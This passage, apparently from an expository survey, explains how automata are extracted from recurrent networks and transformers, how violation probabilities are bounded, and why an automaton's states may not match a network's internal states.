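For PDFAs, Mayr and colleagues' 2023 guarantee concerns the class of a next-token distribution, not the probability of a violation. One could apply the method for violations to a language model by turning the requirement into a yes/no question about each prefix, such as whether a forbidden token has a probability above 0.01. BEAVER computes its bounds without sampling.

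A user can bound the probability that a whole string from the network violates a requirement by adding the estimated distance to the automaton's violation probability. If the automaton violates the requirement with probability 0.02 and the distance is at most 0.08, the network violates it with probability at most 0.10. Sampling strings from the network and counting violations would answer this question more directly. The automaton is more useful when there are many requirements to check, or when someone wants to see which sequences lead to a violation.

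### States of the automaton and states of the network

Each state of an extracted automaton is a class of prefixes after which the network makes similar predictions. The learner compares only predictions, so it cannot distinguish mechanisms that produce the same ones. For example, one network could track the parity of the a's by flipping one number at each a, while another could recount the a's at every step and check whether the total is even. Both networks would yield the same two-state automaton.

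A network can also keep information that doesn't affect its predictions. Suppose it tracks the parity of both the a's and the b's, but its predictions depend only on the parity of the a's. The network distinguishes four cases internally, while the automaton has two states because the parity of the b's doesn't affect the predictions for any continuation. An automaton can therefore match the network's predictions exactly on every string and still have a different structure from the network's own.

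If we replaced a recurrent network's whole memory vector after one prefix with its vector after another, the network would continue exactly as it does after the second prefix, because the vector determines all later predictions. The learner has already found that the two prefixes have similar continuations, so this would not show that they share an internal state. A better test would be to look for a part of the vector that records parity, change only that part, and check whether the predictions change as the automaton implies.

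Some extraction methods use the network's internal vectors. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (2024) describes one for accept-or-reject networks. The method divides the vectors into coarse groups and refines the groups only as far as it needs to answer equivalence queries. In some experiments, the extracted automaton was large and complex, although a small one could describe the intended language. The network had seemed perfect but had not learned the intended rule, and the extraction found strings that the network misclassified. The groups helped find these errors, but L* still learned the automaton by querying the network on strings.

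Among neural networks, recurrent networks are the most natural to compare with automata. Weiss and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, like a PDFA, has one next-token distribution for each state, and that the state and the next symbol determine the next state. They add that their algorithm also works on transformers, but that the analogy to PDFAs does not hold there. A transformer uses a growing record of the earlier tokens instead of updating a single state, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that its internal states almost surely never repeat. An automaton extracted from a transformer may therefore return to an earlier state when the transformer almost surely does not, even if the automaton predicts the transformer's output well.
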